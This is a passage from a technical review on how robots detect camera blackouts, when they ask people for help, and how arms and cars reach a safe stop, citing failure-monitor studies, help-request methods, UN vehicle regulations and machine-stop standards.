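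Xu and colleagues report that logpZO was more accurate and faster than STAC. In Römer and colleagues' tests, the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC), and logpZO raised the alarm somewhat earlier, on average at 35% of the maximum run length against 42%. STAC was clearly more accurate on the task of pushing the T (0.71 against 0.55), and logpZO was slightly more accurate on the chair task (0.92 against 0.88). Neither study gives much reason to expect one method to do better than the other when a camera goes dead.

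### Reading the policy's internal activations

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a policy's internal activations change before it fails. They ran OpenVLA, an openly available VLA model with 7 billion parameters, on five simulated LIBERO tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the model's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes.

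They recorded the activations of one layer at every step and trained a probe on them to separate the last steps before a failure from earlier ones. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For comparison, they shifted the input image slightly several times and measured how much the policy's actions differed.

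They report the results as AUROC, which here is the probability that a random step from the 15 steps before a failure gets a higher score than a random step from outside that window. Random guessing would again give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Signal | Test condition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe | Black rectangle | 0.972 |
| Disagreement between actions | Black rectangle | 0.496 |
| Same probe, no retraining | Shifted camera image | 0.689 |

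The partly blinded policy's actions were thus no more unsettled just before a failure than at other times. This fits the worry that a policy can act steadily even when it is wrong. But it doesn't rule out every measure of action uncertainty, because FIPER's entropy score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 with other policies and disturbances.

The 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe would do on new runs, because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, as Mahato and Ren stress. The drop to 0.689 suggests that much of what the probe learned was specific to the rectangle. The 0.689 is also hard to interpret, because the software filled the edges of the shifted images with black pixels, so the probe could have been responding to black areas in both tests.

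In another condition, with the image's colours altered, none of the 100 episodes failed, whereas 43 failed with clean images. Altered colours are unlikely to help a policy that much, so something else may have differed between the runs.

The probe would also have raised alarms too often. Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from individual steps in clean episodes, and it then started an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode. Some may have been justified, since many clean episodes failed. But a threshold that 5% of steps exceed is bound to trigger often, since about 15 steps in a 300-step episode would be over it. Conformal calibration avoids this by basing the threshold on the highest score in each run.

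Unlike FIPER, a probe of this kind needs examples of failure. SAFE, a related detector from 2025, uses a small classifier trained on internal features, and according to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) it transfers across tasks and policies. Examples are easier to get for blackouts than for most faults, because an engineer can produce thousands of blackouts in a simulator by setting pixels to zero, without damaging anything.

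### Checking the picture against the arm

ActFovea, a monitor by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares the camera images with the robot's position and movement. It uses the joint angles and recent actions to calculate where the gripper should appear in each camera's image and how it should move there, then estimates where the gripper actually appears. If the joints have moved the gripper 5 cm but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. The software combines this evidence with the images' timestamps and their similarity to earlier images to produce a risk score.

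A still picture can mean either that there is a fault or that the arm is waiting. Once the arm moves, comparing the picture with the joint sensor readings distinguishes the two.

Yu and colleagues tested ActFovea with π₀ on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 episodes per condition. When both cameras froze, the unprotected policy succeeded in 3.05% of episodes. With ActFovea, all 2,000 episodes ended in what they call a safe failure, in which the software sets the arm's motion to zero and repeats the last gripper command. The arm made an average of two more small movements after detection, compared with 259 when the software could not stop it. That count excludes any movements before detection. "Safe" means only that the motion stopped, and they give no guarantee against collisions.

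A simpler monitor, which pauses the arm when images are old or repeated, scored zero safe failures in the same test. That score understates its performance, because it held the arm still at 96.55% of queries but never declared the attempt over, so Yu and colleagues counted every episode as an unprotected failure. ActFovea's advantage is clearer when images arrive three frames late. It raised success from 76.2% to 86.0%, while the simpler monitor paused so persistently that no task succeeded. With undisturbed images, ActFovea did not lower the success rate, so it can't have stopped many good runs.

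ActFovea might classify a blackout as a frozen camera feed, because perfectly black frames are identical and show no motion when the arm moves. But the software also gives less weight to low-confidence measurements, and missing camera evidence only adds to the risk score. Yu and colleagues report no test with black images, so it isn't clear whether ActFovea would stop the arm or merely slow it.

### Does blackout training weaken the alarm?

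Suh and colleagues found that training on black frames can make a policy much better at working without a camera. This training may also make black frames look familiar to a novelty monitor, which would then be less likely to raise an alarm. None of these researchers compared a monitor's alarms before and after blackout training, so what follows is inference from how the monitors work.

FIPER's predictor network is not trained directly on the policy's training data but on successful runs collected later. If those runs contain no black frames, the predictor has still not been trained on any. But training the policy to ignore black images may have changed the image encoder. It could have moved the embeddings of black images closer to those of ordinary ones, which would lower the unfamiliarity score. The action scores would probably fall too, because the policy has learned a definite response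 to black images.

A more avoidable problem arises when the calibration runs include blackouts. Suppose an engineer wants the 50 runs to cover everything the policy can handle, so includes 10 successful runs with a blackout, and every blackout run scores higher than every ordinary one. The threshold, the 49th smallest score, is then the second-highest blackout score, and a new blackout run has only a 2/11 (18%) chance of exceeding it. With two blackout runs among the 50, the chance would be 2/3. With none, the monitor would catch every such blackout.

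A monitor should report a black camera even if the policy can still complete the task, because somebody has to replace the camera. FIPER is meant to predict failures, so an alarm would count as false in the many episodes that π₀.₅ completed with a black scene camera after blackout training. With a black wrist camera, though, the trained policy still failed in about a quarter of episodes, possibly with steady, consistent actions that gave no warning.

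The conflict arises only if one alarm has to serve both purposes. A brightness check can detect the dead camera whatever the policy has learned, while a separate monitor predicts whether the task is likely to fail.

### The missing blackout test

No result with a fully black image appears to exist for any of these monitors. The table shows how close their tests came.

| Monitor | What it measures | Disturbances in its tests |
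|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Unfamiliar embeddings and undecided actions | Changed objects and positions |
| FAIL-Detect | Mainly unfamiliar observations | A crumpled towel, a spatula, a person's interference |
| Sentinel | Agreement between plans, and task progress | Changed object shapes and chair positions |
| OpenVLA probe | Internal activations | A black rectangle, shifted images, altered colours |
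| ActFovea | Agreement between images and movement | Frozen, delayed or partly covered images, drifting actions |

An engineer could run much of the missing test on recordings. The software would take successful runs, replace the images with black ones from a random moment onwards, query the policy again and count the alarms. This would show whether the scores rise at all, but not where the arm goes after the fault. It would also give an estimate of how often the monitor misses a blackout, which conformal calibration does not provide. If the monitor caught all of 59 independent blackouts of this kind, the engineer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them.

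## Deciding when to ask a person for help

After an alarm, the robot can carry on, stop and wait, or stop and call a person. Each option has a drawback, and a simple rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

### Comparing three costs

Let *p* be the chance of failure if the robot continues, *F* the cost of a failure, *A* the cost of interrupting a person and *w* the cost of each idle minute. The expected costs are then:

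- **Continue:** *p* × *F*
- **Stop silently:** *w* × minutes until somebody notices
- **Stop and ask:** *A* + *w* × minutes until somebody helps

Suppose a failure is 20 times as bad as asking for help, and the person answers at once. The robot should then continue if *p*, the chance of failure, is below 1/20, or 5%. Suh and colleagues measured failure rates of about 4.7% with good cameras and 78.7% with one camera black from the start. The robot should carry on at the first rate and ask at the second.

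The 4.7% case is so close to the limit that an error of half a percentage point in the estimate could reverse the decision, and no monitor described so far is that precise. In the 78.7% case, even a large error wouldn't change the decision.

The table adds an idle cost of 0.5 per minute and assumes somebody walks into the kitchen after two hours. All the costs are invented.

| Situation | Continue | Stop silently | Stop and ask | Cheapest |
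|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% chance of failure | 4.7 | 60 | 5 | Continue |
| 78.7% chance of failure | 78.7 | 60 | 5 | Ask |
| 4.7% chance, irreversible damage (*F* = 1,000) | 47 | 60 | 5 | Ask |
| 30% chance, immediate reply | 30 | 60 | 5 | Ask |
| 30% chance, reply after an hour | 30 | 60 | 35 | Continue |

Irreversible damage, such as a burn, lowers the limit from 5% to 0.5%. A slow reply raises it, to 35% in this example. If both apply, the damage usually matters more. With *F* at 1,000, for example, the robot in the last row should wait the hour for a reply.

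The robot can try a harmless repair before asking a person for help. Suppose restarting the camera driver has a penalty of 1 and works half the time, and asking for help has a penalty of 5. If the robot tries the restart first, the average penalty is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, less than the 5 for asking immediately. The arm has to stay safely still during the attempt.

The rule also assumes that the person can prevent the failure. An arm can drop its load within seconds of a blackout, and nobody reads and answers a message that fast. So the robot has to stop in a state where it can wait safely, and then ask for help.

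### Confident, ambiguous or incapable

To decide what to ask for, a robot needs to identify why it might fail, as well as how likely it is to fail. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which distinguishes cases where the robot is uncertain what the user wants from cases where it can't do what the user wants.

UPS samples ten action sequences from the robot's policy. A world model predicts the images each sequence would lead to, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". The vision-language model then estimates the probability that each option is what the user asked for, and the software keeps every option above a cut-off.

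The next table uses probabilities from Yuan and colleagues' own illustration, with a cut-off of 0.3 chosen here as an example.

| Request | Back left hole | Back right hole | Failed insertion | None of the above | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left corner | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Inserts the block |
| The side of my dominant hand | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Asks "left or right?" |
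| Front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Asks a person to take over |

In the first case, one action remains, so the robot is confident. In the second, two options remain, so the request is ambiguous. In the third, only "none of the above" remains, so the robot is incapable, meaning none of the movements it has sampled will do the job. A person then steers the arm with a control device, and the software uses the corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the policy's actions.

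Yuan and colleagues set the cut-off by conformal calibration. They collected 80 scenarios, half with ambiguous instructions, and labelled every correct option at each stage of the task. For each scenario they recorded the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option. With a target of 85%, the cut-off has to be low enough to keep all the correct options in at least 69 of the 80 scenarios. Calibration here limits how often the robot discards a correct option, rather than limiting false alarms as it did in the monitors described earlier.

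The 85% is an average over all scenarios, so the rate for rare kinds of trouble could be much lower. According to the appendix of *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, the 80 calibration scenarios for the real arm included two in which the policy could not grasp the cup and ten in which it could not place it. Incapable cases therefore made up at most 15% of the set, and a model could misjudge nearly all of them and still meet the target. Yuan and colleagues checked each class separately and report good coverage, but their test set for the real arm had only five or six incapable cases.

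Vision-language models also tend to be overconfident. If all ten samples put the block in the right-hand hole, the model may approve that hole without accounting for a left-handed user. UPS therefore has the model list the user's possible intentions and their probabilities first, then judge the options under each intention. If the model gives left-handedness a probability of 10%, it assigns about 10% to "none of the above". Without this step, reaching the same coverage requires a lower cut-off, so the robot asks more unnecessary questions.

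### What the trials found

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on one simulated task (fitting a square nut onto a peg) and two tasks with a real arm. They compared it with the unaided policy and with Forewarn, an earlier steering method whose probabilities are not calibrated. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials, and the figure for clear instructions comes before the one for ambiguous instructions.

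| Method | Simulated nut | Real cup | Real block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 45%, 25% | 35%, 35% | 30%, 30% |
| Forewarn | 65%, 25% | 80%, 50% | 65%, 40% |
| UPS with questions | 60%, 55% | 85%, 65% | 70%, 55% |
| UPS after retraining | 70%, 65% | 90%, 80% | 75%, 70% |

When instructions are clear, most of the improvement comes from predicting and selecting actions, which both UPS and Forewarn do. Asking questions helps mainly when instructions are ambiguous. In the ambiguous cup trials, Forewarn carried out a wrong action in 8 of 20 cases, and UPS did so in 2.

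The retrained version succeeded more often but also failed without warning more often. Before retraining, the robot correctly called for help in 6 of the 40 cup trials and carried out a wrong action in 3. After retraining, it carried out a wrong action in 6 and never called for help, except to ask clarifying questions. The numbers are too small to be sure of a trend, but they are a reason to retest how a robot asks for help whenever its policy changes. Yuan and colleagues do recalibrate after retraining.

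UPS also needed less human effort than the alternatives. On the cup task, people intervened in an average of 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and chose when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered a request for help. The comparison favours UPS somewhat, because a clarifying question counts as a single step however long the person takes to read and answer it.

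### Why a total blackout belongs in the incapable class

If every camera is black and the arm has to pick up a loose cup, the right answer is "none of the above". Asking which cup the user meant would not help, because the robot doesn't know where the cup is. A robot sliding a dishwasher rack along its rails may still be able to finish without cameras, so the right answer depends on the task as well as on the cameras.

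UPS might not classify a robot with black cameras as incapable by itself. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predicted images match what will happen, and they did not test a blackout. Like the decoder in McAllister and colleagues' robot car, the world model might turn a black frame into a clear picture. If that picture showed a cup landing in a bin, the vision-language model would approve it. A brightness check before the prediction could classify the robot as incapable directly.

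The kind of help matters too. In Yuan and colleagues' trials, the person correcting the arm made up for a skill that the policy lacked. A blind arm may have all the skill it needs, and no amount of retraining will reconnect a cable. It could need any of the following:

| Kind of help | What the person does | When it works in a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Uncovers, reconnects or replaces the camera | When somebody can reach the robot |
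| Remote control (teleoperation) | Steers the arm from a distance | Only with another view of the scene |
| Permission (remote assistance) | Approves a movement that the robot has proposed | When the person can see that the path is clear |

A remote operator who relies on the robot's cameras gets the same black images as the policy. The operator's joystick is useful only if there is a separate camera, perhaps on the kitchen ceiling, or someone in the room to describe the scene.

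### Choosing an option, or calling a stronger policy

KnowNo, an earlier method described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), asks a person to choose what the robot should do next. A language model is given a description of the scene and writes up to four possible next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here" and uses conformal calibration to select which options to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses among them or halts the robot. In Ren and colleagues' tests, KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

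This works well for a request such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. After the person chooses the plastic bowl, a separate control program has to pick it up, and the guarantee about completing tasks assumes it can. If the plan is right 85% of the time but the blind arm carries it out 1% of the time, the whole task succeeds less than 1% of the time. The 1% is roughly the best retention of the unmodified GR00T N1.5 in the blind pick-and-place tests.

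KnowNo might not ask for help when the cameras go black. Its description of the scene can come from an object detector, and if the software keeps using the last list of objects, the blackout won't increase the language model's uncertainty. The model may then choose one sensible step, and the arm would attempt it without working cameras.

Later work has moved towards checking what the robot can do. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible, and UPS evaluates the predicted results of the policy's own movements. A feasibility estimate could rule out every action that needs sight if camera status is one of its inputs.

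A robot can also hand control to a stronger policy instead of a person. KAIKAKU's *A Backup Reflex for Physical AI* (2026) describes AEGIS, in which a small policy with 450 million parameters normally drives the arm. A probe reads the policy's internal activations, and when the predicted risk of failure is high, the software switches to π₀.₅, which has about nine times as many parameters. In simulated LIBERO tasks, the small policy alone failed in 646 episodes, and AEGIS recovered 65 of them, or 10.1%. Switching at random moments recovered 33.

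The handovers also caused failures in 10 of the 54 episodes in which the small policy would have succeeded, so even an automatic request for help can do harm. Using the strong policy throughout recovered 31.9% of the lost episodes but took much more computation.

In a blackout, both policies use the same cameras, and a larger network can't find the cup in a black image either. A handover makes sense if the second policy has another sensor or was trained to handle the missing view.

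### Asking after the mistake

A person can't prevent a failure if the request for help comes too late. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, acted as a mentor and supplied an action whenever the first agent asked.

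Trinh and colleagues compared methods by their ask-for-help percentage, the share of time steps at which the agent asks. This is a fair basis for comparison, because an agent that asked at every step would simply be the mentor. They tested these measures of uncertainty:

- the probability of the agent's most likely action
- the raw network score behind that probability (the highest logit)
- the probability of the action the agent actually chose
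- the raw score for that action
- the entropy of all the action probabilities
- an anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, applied either to the raw image or to the agent's internal representation of it

All the methods did better than never asking, but asking at random did better than the five action measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. The agents that used action measures mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough to help.

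To find out how much improvement was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than random asking. The program that received the raw image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues concluded from this that the agent's network probably didn't represent the coin at all, which would explain why measures based on that network failed to detect it.

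A camera fault could cause the same delay if the policy's encoder ignores signs of the fault. Asking at random is hardly practical with a person, because asking at 10% of steps would mean two requests a second for an arm that takes 20 steps a second. The mentor was a program that answered instantly and never got tired. Random timing is also sometimes easy to beat. AEGIS recovered about twice as many episodes as its random version.

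### A robot that asks when success looks unlikely

In *Asking for Help*, Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) tested a rule for when a robot should ask for help, using wheeled robots from the company Everyday Robots that opened latched doors in Alphabet's offices. The network that chooses the robot's movements also predicts a value. They trained it to predict 1 at the end of a successful attempt and −1 at the end of a failed one, with values nearer zero for earlier moments. The robot stops and asks for help if the predicted value stays at or below −0.15 for 20 images in a row (two seconds).

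On more than 2,000 recorded attempts, this rule caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its requests were justified. A version that needed only half a second was nearly as accurate. When Gokmen and colleagues made the rule more sensitive, it caught 97% of failures, but with 57% false positives.

The cost rule can help choose between the two settings. The reported accuracy of 89% implies that about a third of the recorded attempts failed and that the less sensitive setting interrupted about 7% of the successful ones. (The paper's introduction gives 14%, but that appears to be the share of requests that were unnecessary.) The next table applies these rates to 100 attempts by a policy that fails 15% of the time, as the deployed policy did. The calculation assumes that the 57% is the share of successful attempts interrupted, which is the less favourable reading, and that every justified request prevents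 the failure.

| Setting | Requests | Failures missed | Cost with *F* = 100 | Cost with *F* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 81% of failures | 18 | 2.9 | 375 | 2,940 |
| Catches 97% of failures | 63 | 0.5 | 360 | 765 |

When a failure costs 100, the two settings cost nearly the same, although the more sensitive one interrupts people more than three times as often. If each request cost 5.4 instead of 5, the less sensitive setting would be cheaper. When a failure would cause irreversible damage, the more sensitive setting is far better.

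Nobody has reported how the value prediction responds to a black frame. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that it might drift towards the average value in the training data. Most of that data probably came from successful attempts, so the average would be above −0.15 and the robot would not ask for help.

### Too many requests, or none

The calculation assigns a fixed penalty to each request, but people who receive many useless requests may start to ignore them. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of requests affects the people who supervise a robot. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, and could place waypoints on a map when it got stuck. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had found, so they couldn't watch the map all the time.

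Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked at fixed thresholds, such as when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, it used a network trained on recorded missions to ask when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

| Measure | No requests | Fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
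|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by a useful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People reported the highest average workload with the silent robot, presumably because they had to keep checking whether it was stuck. The threshold version asked for help about every 35 seconds, and more than half of its requests led to no useful intervention, but people still reported a lower workload than with the silent robot. Workload was lowest, and the robot explored the most area, when requests were fewer and better timed.

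In this study, asking for help too often did less harm than not asking. But most participants were novices, and three short sessions can't show how people respond after months of false alarms. Having a person watch the robot and decide when to help can also fail. Gokmen and colleagues report that their operators tended to step in too early, because a successful movement looked odd, or too late, because the situation turned dangerous too quickly.

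The learned version could also fail when a camera is dead. It asks for help more often when it predicts that a person can provide it. If the only help in its training data were waypoints from a distant operator, it might learn that requests during a blackout don't help, and stop making them. A confirmed camera fault should therefore trigger a request regardless of what the network predicts.

When a camera goes black, the robot should send one request for help, keep it up to date, and send another only if something changes or nobody responds. A monitor that checks the camera 20 times a second and keeps no record of its earlier alarms would send 1,200 messages a minute about the same fault.

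### What the request should contain

A well-timed request can still fail if the reader doesn't understand it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had people write requests on behalf of a robot in an online game. Other players then tried to carry out these requests without being able to ask questions. Only some players saw extra information, such as the names of the robot's parts.

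Across 321 requests that both kinds of player attempted, informed players succeeded on 76.9% and uninformed players on 60.1%. The gap was largest when players had to connect two robot parts. The parts' names were made up, so an uninformed player who read "connect the Vornak to the Torvin" could only guess. Uninformed players did better when the request also described the parts' shape or colour. The gap was similar for requests written by language models, with success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%.

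Ekpo and colleagues did not test camera faults, but the lesson carries over easily: "scene camera offline" is of little use to someone who doesn't know which object is the scene camera. For the arm with the coffee, a request could contain the following:

| Item | Example | Why the person needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | "I can't see. Both cameras are sending black pictures." | Two failures at once suggest a shared cause |
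| Since when | "Since 14:32 today." | Somebody may remember switching off a light or moving a cable |
| Last good image and its age | The picture, labelled "54 seconds old", with the age still counting | The scene may have changed since |
| What the robot holds | "A full cup of hot coffee." | The person could be burned, or could take the cup away first |
| What it has done | "I have stopped. I switched on my lamp and restarted the cameras, but the pictures are still black." | Nobody needs to repeat these steps |
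| Which help it needs | "Please come to the kitchen and check the white cable under the left end of the counter." | The person knows whether to come, steer or approve |

Leaving out the age of the image when asking for help is an easy and dangerous mistake. A sharp picture of an empty counter looks like a live view, so a remote operator might trust it and approve a movement towards someone who has walked in since it was taken.

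What the robot is requesting also determines who should receive the message. A request for repair should go to someone near the robot, and a request for permission should go to someone who can see the arm and its surroundings. If it isn't clear who will read the message, the robot should describe the cable by name, colour and position.

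## Reaching a safe state before help arrives

The safe state depends on the machine. A car can stop in its lane. A robot arm can hold its load in mid-air as long as its motors have power. A helicopter has to land before it can wait for help.

### A car with a driver on board

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) details what a car must do when its automation fails. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without driver input. These systems may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to *UN R157*, a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

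The system has to check itself for faults continuously. One example in the regulation is to check that, since the car started, the system has detected at least one object as far away as the detection range the manufacturer declares. This tests a camera better than looking for error messages, because a camera covered by a cloth may report no error but will not detect a lorry 46 metres away.

If a fault affects the system's ability to meet the regulation, the software must immediately issue a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over. The failure of a single sensor can be enough to require one.

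| Time since the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual signal, add a sound or vibration, and suspend any film or game on the driver's displays |
| 4 s at the latest | Intensify the warning and include a vibration |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, start a minimum risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |
| At standstill | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on, and stay put until someone gives a manual command |

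The minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can still change lanes safely, and otherwise it is the car's own lane.

A ten-second wait is reasonable only because the car has already checked that the driver can respond. It monitors the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Few robots check whether their contact person is awake before starting a task.

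The car may skip the ten-second wait after a severe failure and start the manoeuvre at once. The United Nations rules do not treat a single failed sensor as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. Each manufacturer declares which failures trigger an immediate stop. A total loss of sight surely belongs on that list, though the regulation does not mention it.

### Why a blind car cannot wait for an answer

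The regulation requires the system to keep driving during the ten seconds. It can do that if one sensor out of several has failed. If none is left, the car is driving on a memory of the road. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* and braking at *a*, it travels

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the car travels 167 m during a ten-second wait and another 35 m while braking at 4 m/s². The regulation requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m at this speed. If the last good image showed 46 m of road, the car reaches the end of that stretch after 2.8 seconds and travels roughly another 155 m before stopping, without any information about what is ahead.

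Immediate braking gives a much better result. The regulation's minimum detection ranges are based on braking at 5 m/s², so the next table uses that figure for the immediate stop. The last column shows how long the car could continue at full speed after the last good image and still stop within the road visible in that image.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left to react |
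|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

Counting five black frames at 30 frames a second takes 0.17 seconds. At the higher speeds, that leaves about 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up pressure, which is tight but possible. Braking at 4 m/s², the car would need 96 m to stop from 100 km/h and 163 m from 130 km/h. Both distances exceed the minimum range, but the regulation allows harder braking after a severe failure.

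The calculation assumes that the blind car stays in its lane and that nobody enters the stretch of road ahead after the last image is taken, though another car could easily do so. Even on a straight road, a heading error of half a degree makes the blind car drift 0.3 m sideways over 35 m. Most lanes are wide enough for that, but over the full 200 m of waiting and braking the car drifts about 1.8 m and ends up partly in the next lane.

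When every sensor has failed, the safe stop can't depend on the driver responding. The car has to start braking first, then prompt the driver to take over while it brakes. If the driver takes over two seconds later, the early braking has done very little harm, apart from creating some risk from the traffic behind.

### A car without a driver

A driverless car has nobody to accept a transition demand. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. It calls the final state a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 and above, the system must reach the minimal risk condition on its own. The definition doesn't specify where the car must stop, so stopping in its own lane can qualify.

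Newer United Nations rules extend the same duty to cars without drivers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs's list of amendments. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and keep reporting on how the cars perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

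The forum also prepared a companion global technical regulation. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes how that text separates systems that rely on a "fallback user" from systems that don't. If there is no fallback user, or the user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A drafting change of May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this phrase in one table. The new wording seems more accurate, because a car that can no longer see reduces its risk by stopping in the middle lane, but the remaining risk is not minimal.

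These rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer submits to the authorities. An assessor could therefore ask the manufacturer to calculate the blind distance using the car's own braking, detection time and sensor range, and to state which sensors would still work after a fault that blacks out all the cameras.

The sensors that still work also determine where the car can stop. Regulation No. 157 allows a lane change only if the car can sense the road ahead, beside and behind it and has no fault that makes the change unsafe. A car with a separately powered radar might still reach the hard shoulder, but one with no working sensors has to stop in its lane, where a driverless robotaxi blocks traffic until somebody deals with it.

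### Three kinds of stop for a robot arm

Without power, a stationary car normally stays where it is, but an arm holding a load may move. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the power.

| Category | Power during the stop | Power afterwards | Effect on an arm carrying coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Off | The brakes clamp the joints with a jolt, and some grippers let go |
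| 1 | On until the arm is at rest | Off | The arm slows smoothly, but some grippers then let go |
| 2 | On | On | The arm slows smoothly and keeps its grip |

Most industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails, so the arm may sag a little but won't collapse. The gripper is often a bigger risk. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold without electricity, but a vacuum gripper loses its hold once the pump stops and air leaks in. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, which means it cuts power to the actuators either immediately or once the robot has stopped. Pressing the emergency stop because the cameras seem to have failed may therefore make the robot drop what it is holding.

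How sharply the arm stops also matters. If it carries the cup at 1 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds, it travels 5 cm and decelerates at 10 m/s². The surface of the coffee then tilts by about 45 degrees, and in a cup 8 cm wide it climbs about 4 cm up one side. If the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the coffee climbs only 0.8 cm, but the arm travels 25 cm blind. An engineer has to choose between the risk of a spill and the risk of hitting something. In a crowded kitchen, it is probably best to carry coffee more slowly.

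ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025, applies these ideas to industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including the gripper. The standard distinguishes the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safety device such as a light curtain can trigger automatically. A protective stop may leave the motors on if a safety function keeps checking that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. This monitored standstill relies on the joint sensors, so it still works when the cameras fail. The installation must also prevent a power failure from releasing a load dangerously.

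These provisions alone do not make the arm stop when a camera goes black, because the camera that feeds a learned policy normally lies outside the safety system, which has its own sensors and reliability requirements. The arm will make a protective stop after a blackout only if the engineer connects the brightness check to the protective stop. Both parts are also written for industry, whereas a home kitchen has no fence or trained operator and may have a child in it.

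Cutting the power to a legged robot is hazardous, as the two-legged Cassie's fall showed. It needs something closer to a category 1 stop, in which it lowers itself to the ground under control before switching off. It also needs to check that the floor beneath it is clear, and without cameras it may have to rely on foot contact alone.

### Holding still or backing away

Holding position keeps the arm in the space it already occupies, whereas retracting moves it through space the cameras can no longer monitor. Earlier information that the path was clear quickly becomes outdated.

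Suppose the arm was moving at 0.5 m/s before it stopped, and immediately backs away at the same speed. It passed a point 10 cm back 0.2 seconds before stopping and takes another 0.2 seconds to return there, so the information about that point is 0.4 seconds old. For a point half a metre back, it is 2 seconds old. If the arm waits a minute before retracting, each figure grows by a minute, and somebody may well have leaned in by then to see what was wrong. The arm should therefore retreat only if it can do so immediately, slowly and over a short distance.

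Holding still is the wrong choice in a few situations. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against the counter, a stiff hold keeps pressing, so the arm should yield or back off. ISO 10218 also requires a way to move the joints without motor power to free a trapped person. If the arm has stopped above a lit hob, the cup may heat up or the cable's sleeve may melt. The engineer has to decide in advance which positions are safe for waiting, because the arm can't check its surroundings without cameras.

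A category 2 stop lasts only as long as the robot has power. An arm on mains power can hold a cup for days. A mobile robot should work out how long it can hold the load on battery power and include that figure in its request for help.

### A helicopter that cannot wait in the air

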